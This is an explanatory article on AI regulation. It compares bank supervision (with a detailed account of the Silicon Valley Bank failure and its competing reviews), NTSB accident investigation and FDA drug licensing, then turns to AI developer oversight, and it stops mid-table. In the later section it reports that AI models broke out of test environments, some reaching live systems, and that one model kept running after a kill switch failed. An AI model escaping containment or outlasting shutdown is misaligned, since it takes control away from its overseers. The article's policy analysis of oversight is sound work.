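# Bank supervision, accident investigation and drug licensing as models for regulating AI

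## Why are banks, transport accidents and drugs compared with AI?

Governments oversee banks, transport and medicines in different ways. Bank regulators examine banks while they are operating, and publish reports on the ones that fail. When an aircraft or train crashes, an agency investigates and publishes the causes to make similar crashes less likely. Drug regulators decide whether a medicine may go on sale, then keep looking for side effects that the trials missed. Researchers have proposed using one or more of these methods to oversee artificial intelligence since the mid-2010s, and politicians and heads of AI companies have made similar proposals more recently.

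Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland known mainly for work on user interfaces, proposed an early version of the idea. In *The dangers of faulty, biased, or malicious algorithms requires independent oversight*, an opinion article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Shneiderman (2016) began with the recent crash of a driverless car and argued that finance, healthcare, communications and transport faced similar dangers. Shneiderman called for a National Algorithms Safety Board modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents but does not regulate transport.

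Shneiderman made the case again in a lecture at the Alan Turing Institute in London on 30 May 2017. According to Quartz's report on the lecture, *A pioneering computer scientist wants algorithms to be regulated*, the board would investigate failures and inform the public about them, much as bank regulators report on failed banks, transport watchdogs look into major accidents and drug licensing bodies look out for toxic side-effects. These tasks all begin after something has gone wrong or a drug is already in use. But bank and drug regulators also do a lot of work before then, and much of the later argument about AI is over whether an official should be able to do the same, by inspecting an AI company that has not failed or holding back a model that nobody has used yet.

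### Algorithms, models and the firms behind them

An algorithm is a procedure that a computer follows to solve a problem. Quartz's examples from 2017 are algorithms that set prices on stock markets, fly aircraft on autopilot, calculate insurance risks and plan routes for delivery trucks. In a conventional program, a person writes the instructions. In machine learning, the American Planning Association's PAS Memo explains, developers instead supply examples of inputs with the right outputs, and an automated method produces the program from them. People call the resulting machine-learned models black boxes because often nobody, including the people who trained them, can follow how they get from input to output.

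This matters for oversight because a learned model can do well in tests and still fail on cases unlike its training examples. Quartz described a Stanford program that beat dermatologists at spotting skin cancer in photographs. Its training pictures showed mostly white skin, so it might miss cancers in patients with darker skin. A reviewer who looked only at the program's overall accuracy would have no reason to suspect that problem.

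Hand-written algorithms can also kill. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) discusses MCAS, the automatic control system on Boeing's 737 MAX that contributed to two fatal crashes. MCAS relied on a single sensor. Its designers were so sure it could not fail that they left it out of the user manual, and pilots were not trained to override it. The aircraft had passed government safety certification, so the case supports Shneiderman's call for investigation after a failure and shows that a review beforehand can miss a fatal flaw.

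Nearly all of Shneiderman's early examples were systems that did one job. The debate in 2026 is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which can write software, answer medical questions and carry out long tasks for their users. The firm that makes a model is its developer, and a firm that uses it in a product or service is a deployer. A hospital that buys access to another company's model to summarise patients' notes is a deployer. If a summary leaves out an allergy, the fault might lie with the model, the way the hospital set it up, or both, and an investigator would need records from both firms to tell.

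### Three kinds of oversight

Shneiderman divided independent oversight by when it takes place. Planning oversight is review of a system before anyone builds or releases it, and the main example was local zoning boards. In a radio interview, Science Friday's *Can You Hold An Algorithm Accountable?* (2017), Shneiderman compared it to house-building, where a board reviews the plans beforehand and an inspector later certifies that people may live in the finished house. The 2016 article proposed an algorithm impact statement for software, modelled on the environmental impact statements that precede large construction projects. Drug licensing is a more demanding advance review than either, and the lawyer Andrew Tutt used it as the model for a proposed "FDA for algorithms", after the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

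Continuous monitoring is expert review of a system or firm while it operates. Shneiderman's example in the 2016 article was FDA inspectors. In the lecture slides, *Algorithmic Accountability* (2017), it was the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which also supervises banks. A drug inspector examines how a company makes a product, while a bank supervisor assesses whether the whole company is sound.

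The third kind, retrospective analysis, is the investigation of a failure after it has happened. Shneiderman's example was always the NTSB. Such investigations depend on good records. Aircraft carry flight data recorders, and at a 2019 workshop reported by GeekWire, Shneiderman called for "a flight data recorder for every algorithm." Shneiderman told Science Friday that no standard existed for how an algorithm should log its use, and that investigators lacked tools for finding a pattern in a log of a million or a billion lines.

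The history of the airbag gives one reason to have all three. Airbags save about 2,500 lives a year, according to Shneiderman in the same radio interview, but early designs killed some children and other passengers. Engineers made them safer after seeing what happened in real cars. A strict enough review in advance might have prevented those deaths, or it might have kept a life-saving device off the road for longer. Regulators face the same choice with any new technology. Regulation before release can prevent harm, but it has to rely on tests and predictions. After release, regulators can use evidence of what happened, but by then some people have been harmed.

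Others have since adopted the three-part scheme. *Independent Oversight*, an entry in the catalogue of responsible-AI practices from CSIRO, the Australian science agency, defines independent oversight by the same three activities and adds that reviewers should have no conflict of interest with the organisation they review.

### Independence and enforcement

Near the end of the 2017 slides, Shneiderman asked anyone designing an oversight body to consider how independent it is and whether it has subpoena power, which is the legal authority to compel people to testify or hand over documents. He also asked whether the body can enforce its recommendations.

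Shneiderman cited the NTSB as an example of independence to learn from. Congress made it separate from other agencies and funds it separately because, as Shneiderman told Science Friday, it often has to investigate those agencies' work. Subpoena power probably matters even more for AI than for transport, because investigators can collect wreckage from a crash site, but the records of what a model did are on the developer's and deployer's computers.

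Independence also protects against regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the firms it regulates rather than the public. Capture can happen without bribery, since an inspector who spends years at one company may come to see its problems the way its managers do. Shneiderman suggested in 2016 that agencies should rotate inspectors who get too close to a company. For AI, the problem may begin with hiring. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, writes that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector and that most researchers able to evaluate the leading models work for the companies that build them. An agency that wants qualified examiners would have to hire many of them from the firms it examines.

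Shneiderman said in the interview that the board should have enough power to carry out investigations and should publish its reports, but left open whether its recommendations would be enforceable. Shneiderman thought investigation alone would be worthwhile, though planning oversight is closer to what people usually mean by regulation. Shneiderman expected rules for planning oversight to take "a decade or more" to develop, industry by industry.

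Over time, the proposal became less definite about who should oversee algorithms. In 2019 Shneiderman told the workshop that the board might instead be a "SWAT team" of algorithm specialists who join other agencies' investigations, according to GeekWire. The 2020 paper listed accounting firms, insurers, professional bodies and product-testing organisations alongside government agencies. A later article, with Gregory Falco as lead author and Shneiderman as second, proposed independent audits, according to UMIACS's *How Can We Make AI Safe?* In a March 2023 essay, summarised in Maryland Today's *Do We Need a National Algorithms Safety Board?*, Shneiderman asked whether a new board was needed or whether existing agencies such as the FDA and the Securities and Exchange Commission could take on the task.

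Having existing agencies regulate AI makes sense for a system with one job. The FDA can judge software that analyzes skin photographs, and the NTSB has already investigated crashes of Tesla cars that had their driving software on. It is much less clear which agency should regulate a frontier model that the same company sells to hospitals, banks and software firms. Private auditors avoid that problem, but an auditor paid by the developer has no subpoena power and has a reason to please its client.

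### A firm, an event and a product

Bank regulators oversee firms, accident investigators study events, and drug regulators license products. AI can be compared with all three because a developer is a firm, a model is a product, and a failure that hurts someone is an event. This is a large part of why people who agree that AI needs outside oversight choose different comparisons. For instance, Gruver (2026), in *FDR's lesson for AI regulation*, likens today's AI industry to the financial industry of the 1930s and its lack of regulation, while Hatheway points to drug companies, which have to run clinical trials under an FDA framework.

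The table outlines how each regime works in the United States. It also distinguishes rule-making from supervision. Rule-making means writing requirements that apply to every firm of a given kind, such as a minimum amount of capital for banks. Supervision is a regulator's continuing examination of a particular firm. A supervisor may conclude that a bank's managers do not understand the risks they are taking, even if the bank meets every written requirement.

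| | Banks | Transport accidents | Drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the regime deals with | A firm | An event | A product |
| Is there a gate before operation? | Yes: a bank needs a charter to open | Not at the NTSB; for aircraft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design | Yes: the FDA must approve a new drug before sale |
| Who monitors? | Supervisors, among them the Federal Reserve | The transport regulator (for aviation, the FAA) | The FDA and the manufacturer |
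| Who writes the failure report? | The supervisor itself, or its inspector general (an internal watchdog) | The NTSB | Usually the FDA, as part of its own safety reviews |
| Do the findings bind anyone? | The report does not, but supervisors can issue binding orders to banks | No: the NTSB can only recommend | They can: the FDA can order a new warning or withdraw its approval |

Only the transport regime has failures reported on by an agency that had no part in approving or monitoring what failed. That agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), therefore has no such decisions to defend. When a bank collapses, its supervisors may have to explain their own mistakes, and when a drug turns out to be dangerous, the agency that weighs the evidence is the one that approved it.

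The trade-off is that the NTSB cannot enforce its recommendations. Since 2008 it has recommended that aircraft carry equipment that shows pilots the position of nearby traffic, but only Congress or the FAA could make this mandatory. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people, and in February 2026 the equipment was still not mandatory, according to WTOP News' *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as ‘watered-down’ after 67 deaths* (2026). The agency's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told senators that the accident would not have happened if a bill requiring the equipment had been law, as Roll Call's *NTSB chair says Senate bill could have prevented DC air crash* (2026) reported. An algorithms board with the same limits could correctly warn of a danger for years before anybody had to act.

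### Why the comparison became pressing in 2026

For most of a decade, these were largely proposals by academics. But in May 2026 the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said that new AI models should be released only after they have "been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). That summer Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI regulator based on the body that oversees US stockbrokers, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the idea (Ramzanali and Lenhart, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, 2026). By November the accident-investigation model had also reached Congress, in a bipartisan bill for a cyber and AI review board, which DiMolfetta reported amid a series of technology outages (*Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review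 board*, 2026).

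## How do bank regulators watch banks and report on their failures?

Banks take in money that customers can withdraw at any time and put much of it into loans and bonds that take years to be repaid. Even a sound bank can fail if enough depositors ask for their money at once, which is called a run. Governments insure deposits to make runs less likely. Because the insurer pays when a bank fails, governments also send officials to check on banks. In the United States, the insurer is the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which normally covers up to $250,000 per customer at each bank.

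The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervises banks with a national charter. Banks with a state charter have both a state supervisor and a federal one. The federal supervisor is the Federal Reserve (the Fed) for banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System and the FDIC for those that have not. California's regulator and the Fed supervised Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which failed in March 2023.

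### From charter to closure

A bank needs a charter before it opens. Its founders apply to the Comptroller or to a state, with a business plan, details of the people who will run the bank, and proof that it will have enough capital. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its shareholders, so it absorbs losses first. If a bank holds $100 of loans and bonds and owes its depositors $92, its capital is $8, and it can lose $8 before it owes more than it owns. A charter does not expire, so it is weak evidence about a bank that has since tripled in size or moved into a different business.

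Every quarter, a bank files a detailed financial return called a Call Report. It covers what the bank owns and owes, its income and its overdue loans. For bonds, it gives the market value next to the value in the bank's accounts. Anyone can download these returns. Supervisors use them to spot trouble between visits, but the banks prepare the figures themselves, and the returns contain little about whether managers understand the risks they are taking.

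The law requires examiners to inspect each bank on site at least every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks in good health. The largest banks have teams of examiners who work on them all year. Examiners read loan files, question managers and test the bank's controls.

They then score the bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The initials spell CAMELS. Liquidity means the ability to pay out cash when customers want it, and the main market risk for most banks is a change in interest rates. Examiners also use their judgement to give an overall score, rather than averaging the six, so bad management can worsen the overall score of a bank that is making good profits. Regulators keep the scores secret, because news of a bad one could start a run. This secrecy also means that outsiders can't easily tell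 whether supervisors are doing their job until a bank fails.

When examiners find a problem, they usually write it up as a "matter requiring attention", or a "matter requiring immediate attention" if it is urgent. These findings are also confidential. Examiners use them to tell the bank's board and managers what to fix, and check later whether they have fixed it. If the bank hasn't fixed the problem, the regulator can take an enforcement action, which is a legal order backed by penalties. Supervisors decide how long to wait before taking that step.

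Congress took away some of this discretion in 1991. During the 1980s, regulators had let hundreds of insolvent savings institutions stay open, and the losses grew. The 1991 law introduced "prompt corrective action", under which a regulator must take harsher steps as a bank's capital falls. The table uses the simplest measure, capital as a share of total assets. Banks must also pass tests that give riskier assets more weight.

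| Category | Capital as a share of assets | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | No restrictions |
| Adequately capitalised | 4% to 5% | The bank needs a waiver to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 4% | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital, and the regulator limits its growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | The regulator must go further, for example by making the bank raise capital, find a buyer or replace its managers |
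| Critically undercapitalised | 2% or less (on a stricter definition of capital) | The regulator must generally close the bank or take control of it within 90 days |

Closure itself is quick. The authority that chartered the bank shuts it, often on a Friday, and appoints the FDIC as receiver to take over what the bank owns and settle what it owes. By then the FDIC has usually found a buyer. According to a news item carried with ABA Banking Journal's *Fed commissions independent review of Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2026), California's regulators closed Nano Banc, a small bank in Irvine, on 25 September 2026 and appointed the FDIC as receiver, and a Utah bank agreed to take on nearly all its deposits. Most of Nano Banc's customers would have noticed little change.

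### The duty to explain a failure

The 1991 law also requires a review of the regulator when a bank's failure costs the deposit insurance fund more than a set amount. The inspector general of the agency that supervised the bank carries out this "material loss review". Inspectors general work inside the agency but do not report to the officials under review. The threshold has been $50 million since 2014. Congress had set it higher for a few years after the financial crisis, when banks were failing faster than inspectors general could write reports.

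The inspector general must report within six months of a material loss becoming apparent. The report must explain why the bank's problems led to the loss, review how the agency supervised the bank (including its use of prompt corrective action), and recommend ways to prevent a similar loss. The agency must give a copy to anyone who asks. US freedom-of-information law normally lets regulators withhold anything drawn from bank examinations, but the 1991 law removes that exemption for material loss reviews, while still protecting customers' names.

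Britain has a similar duty with a vaguer trigger. Under the Financial Services Act 2012, it falls on the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices how financial firms treat their customers. Each must investigate when something has gone seriously wrong at a firm and a serious failure of regulation appears to have allowed it or made it worse. The regulator reports to the Treasury, which publishes the result. The Treasury can also order an investigation itself. No set level of losses requires the regulator to investigate, so an agency that thinks it did well can decide that it has nothing to investigate.

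One such investigation concerned London Capital & Finance, which sold bonds and was not a bank. It collapsed in January 2019 owing around £237 million to about 11,600 bondholders, many of them ordinary savers. The FCA asked for an outside investigation, and the Treasury ordered one, led by Elizabeth Gloster, a retired Court of Appeal judge. The FCA had authorised the company for some activities, and the company used that approval to reassure people buying its bonds, which the FCA did not regulate. FCA staff looked mainly at the regulated part of the business, even though nearly all the money and risk were in the other part. Gloster's report, published in December 2020, concluded that the FCA's supervision of the company had not allowed the regulator to meet its legal objectives.

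### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served much of the American technology industry. Its deposits roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021 as investors poured money into start-ups, and it put much of the money into long-term bonds that paid low interest. When the Fed began raising interest rates in March 2022, those bonds lost value because investors could buy new ones that paid more. A bank can wait out a loss like this if its depositors don't withdraw their money. SVB's depositors were unusually likely to do so, because about 94% of its deposits were uninsured and most belonged to technology companies backed by the same circle of venture capital firms.

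According to the Tribune, SVB announced on 8 March 2023 that it had lost $1.8 billion after tax by selling bonds and wanted to raise capital. The next day customers withdrew more than $40 billion, roughly a quarter of its deposits. The bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on 10 March, and regulators closed it that day. They seized Signature Bank in New York two days later. Even after the government guaranteed all deposits at both banks, customers of other midsize banks rushed to move their money, "often with a few taps on a mobile device," in the words of the Los Angeles Times' *Fed faults Silicon Valley Bank execs and itself in bank failure* (2023).

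SVB had been through every stage of supervision described above, and its quarterly returns showed how much its bonds had fallen in value. Prompt corrective action, which was written to stop regulators from delaying, was never triggered because the official measure of SVB's capital left out losses on bonds it had not yet sold. Those losses were larger than its capital, but the bank was officially well capitalised until the week it failed.

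Supervisors rated Silicon Valley Bank's (SVB's) liquidity as strong while it was growing quickly, and gave it the limited reviews meant for smaller banks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from its 2023 review. When SVB became large enough to face tougher standards in 2021, the rules gave it a long transition period, and a new team of supervisors needed considerable time to make its first assessments.

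Michelle Bowman, the Fed's Vice Chair for Supervision, said in an October 2026 speech reported by the Ritz Herald that examiners issued 54 matters requiring attention or immediate attention between 2019 and SVB's failure, and that none of them dealt with the core interest-rate and liquidity risks. Blockworks reports that 31 findings were still open when SVB collapsed, against about 10 at other banks under the Fed's supervision. A bank with three times the usual number of unsolved problems is clearly in some kind of trouble, but such a long list can also make it harder to notice the one or two problems that could cause the bank to fail.

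In November 2021 supervisors issued several findings on how SVB managed its liquidity, which seems to conflict with Bowman's statement that none of the 54 findings addressed the core risks. Blockworks also describes a finding from November 2022, in which the Fed told the bank it planned to downgrade its rating for interest-rate risk. SVB failed before the downgrade took effect. The most likely explanation is that examiners spent over a year asking SVB to improve its models, tests and contingency plans, but never told it to hold fewer long-term bonds or rely less on uninsured deposits.

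SVB's private auditor, KPMG, did no better. *This Industry Is a Joke* (2025), a report by Democratic staff on the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, concludes that KPMG finished its audit 14 days before the collapse without acknowledging at least six factors, all known to the firm, that could threaten the bank's survival. KPMG has stood by its audits.

### What the reviews agree on

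SVB's failure cost the insurance fund about $16 billion by the FDIC's 2023 estimate, more than 300 times the threshold for a material loss review. At least five official or officially commissioned reviews followed. California's regulator published an internal review, and its commissioner, Hewlett (2023), told the Senate that banks normally get time to fix problems, but that the timelines in this case "were not acceptable." The Fed published its review on 28 April 2023, seven weeks after the failure. The Fed's inspector general followed in September 2023, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, in March 2024. In 2026 the Fed hired Starling, a consulting firm, to review the failure again, and announced the initial findings that September.

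Michael Barr, then Vice Chair for Supervision, led the Fed's first review of the failure of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB). In his covering letter (Federal Reserve, 2023), he called the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement by the bank" and said the Fed's supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. Later reviewers have all agreed with the second point. The Fed's inspector general found that supervisors did not adapt as SVB grew and did not look hard enough at how rising interest rates would affect its investments, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Watchdog report finds flaws in Fed's supervision of SVB* (2023). The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommended guidance telling examiners of large banks to weigh both future risks and current financial indicators.

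The Fed and the FDIC had identified many concerns at SVB and Signature Bank as early as 2018 but took no enforcement action, according to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024). The report also criticized the Fed's procedures for moving from a minor concern to a legal order as often unclear.

Starling reached much the same conclusion. Bowman presented its first findings in London on 18 September 2026 and said supervisors "knew, or should have known" about SVB's main vulnerabilities as early as March 2022 (Once, 2026, *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act*). That date is early, because interest rates only started to rise that month and most of the damage to SVB's bonds had yet to happen. In October Bowman said, more cautiously, that supervisors had known of the risks at least nine months before the failure, which still left them time to act.

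Starling also blamed SVB's lack of practical preparation for borrowing from the Fed's discount window, which lends cash to banks against good collateral. A bank with plenty of bonds can borrow against them to get through a run, but only if it has set up the arrangements beforehand.

### Where they disagree

The Barr and Starling reviews give different reasons why the supervisors were so slow. The disagreement matters partly for political reasons. In 2018 Congress passed a law that eased the rules for midsize banks, and in 2019 the Fed carried it out with a "tailoring" rule that reduced requirements for banks of about SVB's size. Randal Quarles, Barr's predecessor as Vice Chair for Supervision, designed the rule.

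| | Barr's review (April 2023) | Starling's first report (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Why supervisors were slow | Fed policy had become less assertive, and staff felt they needed more evidence than before | Staff had long been afraid to act unless certain, and did not know who had the authority to decide |
| The 2018–19 deregulation | It lowered SVB's requirements and made supervision less effective | It did not cause the delays |
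| Directives from above | They made supervisors hold back | No directive from Quarles caused the delays |
| Social media | It may have helped to make the run faster | No evidence that it started or sped up the run |

The reviewers were partly answering different questions about deregulation. Barr's team wrote that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made SVB more resilient, in a passage quoted by RegReport's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023). That claim concerns how much capital and cash the bank had to hold. Bowman, relying on Starling, claimed that the 2019 tailoring rule did not cause "the delays in supervisory action." Both claims could be true, because the rule could have left the bank with too little capital and cash going into a crisis while its examiners were slow for unrelated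 reasons. Reports that Starling has cleared deregulation of any part in the failure go further than the sentence Bowman used.

But the two reviews conflict over whether the rule slowed supervisors down. Barr's team wrote that supervisors did not want to appear to be applying large-bank standards to a smaller bank too early, "in light of policymaker directives." Staff also felt they needed more evidence than in the past before issuing findings, which delayed action and sometimes prevented it. Starling's researchers described nearly the same behaviour, writing that examiners thought it personally safer to do nothing than to risk being wrong. The question is whether Fed leaders created this caution after 2017 or it was already there.

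Bowman mainly argues that Quarles left the post in October 2021, before SVB's vulnerabilities were most apparent. This argument is weaker than it looks, because staff who have learned under one boss to collect more evidence don't forget it when the boss leaves, and in 2022 SVB was still in the long transition period that the rules allowed. Two other facts support Starling's view better. Blockworks notes that the total number of the Fed's supervisory findings had been falling since 2014, three years before Quarles arrived, though some of that fall must reflect banks' recovery from the financial crisis. The unclear procedures that the GAO described would also have slowed examiners under any leader.

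Barr's evidence was also limited, because a change in tone is hard to measure. In *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, written the day the review was published, bankregblog called the conclusions about the shift in supervisory policy the review's most interesting and also its most "nebulous." Both explanations are probably right to some degree, since an organisation that was already cautious would have been quick to pick up a message from the top to go easier on banks.

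Barr's review, quoted by The Stack, suggested that social media, digital banking and a tightly connected group of depositors "may have fundamentally changed the speed of bank runs." *Twitter poses a risk to the financial system* (Daniel, 2023) describes an academic study from that April which found that Twitter had helped fuel the run on SVB. Starling commissioned the consultancy Charles River Associates to check this, and the consultancy found that 96% of social media activity about the run came after SVB's failure was inevitable.

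That figure is evidence against the idea that a public panic on Twitter brought down a healthy bank, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because it measures the volume of posts and not their influence. A few early messages from well-known investors could have moved billions of dollars while making up a tiny share of the total. The result also depends on when the analysts thought failure had become inevitable, since an earlier cut-off puts more posts in the "after" group. And venture capitalists could warn the companies they had invested in by text message, email or phone, which a count of public posts would miss. This matters for supervision because a regulator who believes that runs now take hours will want banks to hold more cash than one who thinks SVB was a special case.

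### Who reviews the regulator?

Critics of the Starling review have focused on who wrote it. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal objected to the firm's ties to Quarles in a letter to Bowman on 3 June 2026, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). Quarles had chaired a Starling report on bank supervision that appeared that April, written an opening letter for the firm in 2025, taken part in one of its events in 2024 and given it an interview in 2023. The senators argued that these ties made Starling unlikely to blame policies he had designed, especially as Bowman, who hired the firm, had voted for the 2019 rule. They called the review "a partisan sham" and asked her to end it.

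They also asked whether Starling was trying to sell products to the Fed, which is a different conflict of interest and deserves more attention than it has had. In a press release about two new members of its advisory board, one of them a former president of the New York Fed, Starling (2026) called itself a provider of "supervisory solutions" and said that tools for spotting cultural and behavioural risks were central to its work. Its main finding about SVB was that the Fed had a cultural problem. That may well be correct, as Barr's team had also called for a culture in which supervisors feel able to act under uncertainty. But Starling sells tools for spotting such problems, so it had a commercial reason to find one.

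The Fed makes its public case for the project on its page *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures*, which says that internal staff did the 2023 review quickly and with a limited scope, that the passage of time would allow a more objective look, and that Starling was an "external, independent firm." The aim was to find shortcomings in supervision, not to assign blame. Stephen Scott, Starling's founder, said the inquiry was about "facts, not politics," according to *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure* (Campbell, 2026). Bowman could also point out that the idea was not new, since *initial findings from independent review of Silicon Valley Bank* (Bowman, 2026) dates the first call for an outside review to June 2023. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a further review was unnecessary, but it does little to answer the complaint about Quarles, because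 it asserts Starling's independence without discussing the firm's links to him.

But the Fed's point about the 2023 review is a good one. Barr had been in charge of supervision since July 2022, so he was reviewing his own organisation, and his review partly blamed his predecessor's policies. Bowman's review then cleared policies that she had voted for. Neither fact proves that the findings are wrong, and Barr's review was also hard on supervisors who had worked for him. But each review reached conclusions that suited the person who ordered it, so readers need to be able to check the evidence.

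Barr's review was much easier to check than Starling's because it came with supervisory documents that had previously been confidential. In September 2026 Bowman summarised Starling's findings in a speech, but the Fed held back the full report, and a Starling co-founder said the firm could not share it without its client's permission. Hill (2026), in *Warren Presses Fed For Details of Early SVB Report Access*, reported in October that some outside experts had seen the report early and that Warren wanted to know who had chosen them.

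Starling's investigators also struggled to speak to former officials and obtain documents, according to press reports that Warren cited in a July letter to the Fed's inspector general, also published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). The same reports said the firm wanted the Fed to help cover its legal costs if Congress questioned it about the report. A consulting firm can't compel anyone to talk, so Shneiderman's question about subpoena power applies here too. Hiring an outsider can make a review look more independent but leave the reviewer less able to get evidence.

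Warren asked the inspector general to investigate how the Fed had awarded the contract and whether the review was a waste of public money. She noted that three government reviews already existed, and that two of them, the Fed's own and the inspector general's, had named the deregulation as a contributing factor.

Of all the reviewers, the inspector general had the best-designed role. The office is part of the Fed, whose chair appoints the inspector general, so it is less independent than an agency with no role in supervising banks. But nobody at the Fed had to decide whether to hold a material loss review, when to finish it or whether to publish it, because the law had settled those questions decades before SVB failed. The inspector general can also subpoena documents. Barr and Bowman each chose when to start their review, what it would cover and who would do it. Setting these rules in advance,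 before anyone knows whom a review might embarrass, is an easy way to guard against a report shaped to suit the people involved.

The choice of reviewer matters because regulators act on what reviews conclude. Bowman has cut the Fed's supervision division by about 30%. In response to Starling's findings, examination teams must now send senior officials a monthly report of any matter where they were unsure whether to act. That seems sensible, since examiners who are afraid of being wrong can raise a worry without first having to prove it. By February 2026 Bowman had already told examiners to concentrate on weaknesses that could make a bank fail, and had begun a review of outstanding matters requiring attention to turn less important ones into non-binding observations, according to JD Supra's *Regulatory Realignment* (2026). Starling's first findings came seven months later and have since become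 part of the argument for that policy.

Starling's September report assessed the conclusions of the three earlier government reviews and left new insights for later reports (Campbell, 2026, *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*). The Fed has described the project as a review of the 2023 bank failures, with SVB as its main subject, so later reports could also cover other banks. In July, Starling was asking for its contract to run until January 2027.

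## Could AI companies be supervised as banks are?

If AI companies were supervised as banks are, a supervisor would examine each developer continuously, whether or not it was about to release anything. The developer would report regularly on the models it was training and using, how it was using its computing power, and what had gone wrong. Examiners would work in the offices of the largest developers. They would write up any problems they found and set deadlines for fixing them. They would also read private auditors' reports, but would not rely on them. Deciding whether each new model may go on sale is a separate job, closer to drug licensing.

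The best argument for supervising the company is that a model can do harm before its release, when a regulator that looked only at finished products would have no reason to be present. In September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI confirmed that models had broken out of test environments, in some cases reaching live systems, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). In another incident that month, an automated kill switch failed, and the model ran for over two hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

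*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed design so far for outside checks on developers, uses the term "abstraction error" for cases where an auditor is right about what was examined but wrong about the company. A developer runs many models at once, and an internal tool may have wider permissions than the public product the auditor tested. Someone may change a filter or connect a new tool the week after the test. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still cause harm when other software gives it a long chain of tasks. A company can protect its public service well but guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) poorly, so that a thief could run the model without any of its safeguards. Britain's FCA made a similar mistake with London Capital & Finance when it concentrated on the part of the business that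 it regulated.

### What the companies have promised

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's new term for AI. Each company agreed to four layers of control, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor assesses it, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports.

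The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the government's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committees meet by then, according to the White House statement quoted in The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for auditors to finish an audit.

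A bank has all four layers too, and Silicon Valley Bank had them when it failed. The Accord leaves out the supervisor. President Trump called the standards "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Nothing published by early October gave the task force a role in enforcing the standards, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. The task force's chair, Jay Clayton, once ran the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and has pointed to how financial regulators developed risk models with industry. Scott Kupor, a vice chair, has gone further, suggesting that auditors could report to company boards while officials could still verify compliance and take enforcement action, as MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reported.

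The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may already be able to do some of this, because it can act against companies that deceive the public. A developer that falsely advertised compliance with the Accord would be taking a legal risk. But the FTC would first have to find out, and the Accord gives it no right to see an auditor's report.

State law is firmer. Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to a summary by Tam, *United States*. One California law sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI models, and another creates a public register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence. In November a group advising Governor Gavin Newsom proposed compulsory outside testing through training, development and deployment, and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading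 AI Safety Standards* (2026)). These proposals would need legislation.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the proposal closest to resident bank examiners. Fladgate reports that in a September essay Amodei called for third-party evaluators with permanent access to developers, so that they could verify safety measures. Permanent access would be a big improvement on an annual visit, since an evaluator who is there every week can notice that staff have stopped following a procedure. But a developer can dismiss an evaluator who works for it under contract, while a bank examiner works for an agency that can issue orders.

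| Tool of bank supervision | Equivalent for an AI developer | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly returns | Regular data on models, computing power and incidents | Some states require published safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents, but not a regular return of this kind |
| Examiners on site all year | Evaluators with permanent access | Amodei's proposal |
| Findings with deadlines | Written findings that the developer must act on | Left to each company's own team and board under the Accord |
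| Outside audit | Audit of safety and security | Auditors due by 31 December under the Accord; annual audits in Illinois from 2028 |
| Legal orders | Power to restrict or stop a company's activities | None in the Accord; California's advisers want an emergency shutdown power |

### How much an auditor can see

The word "audit" covers a wide range of work. Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four levels of assurance, according to how confident an outsider can be in the auditor's conclusion. The cost figures are their rough estimates.

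| Level | Time and cost | Access | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
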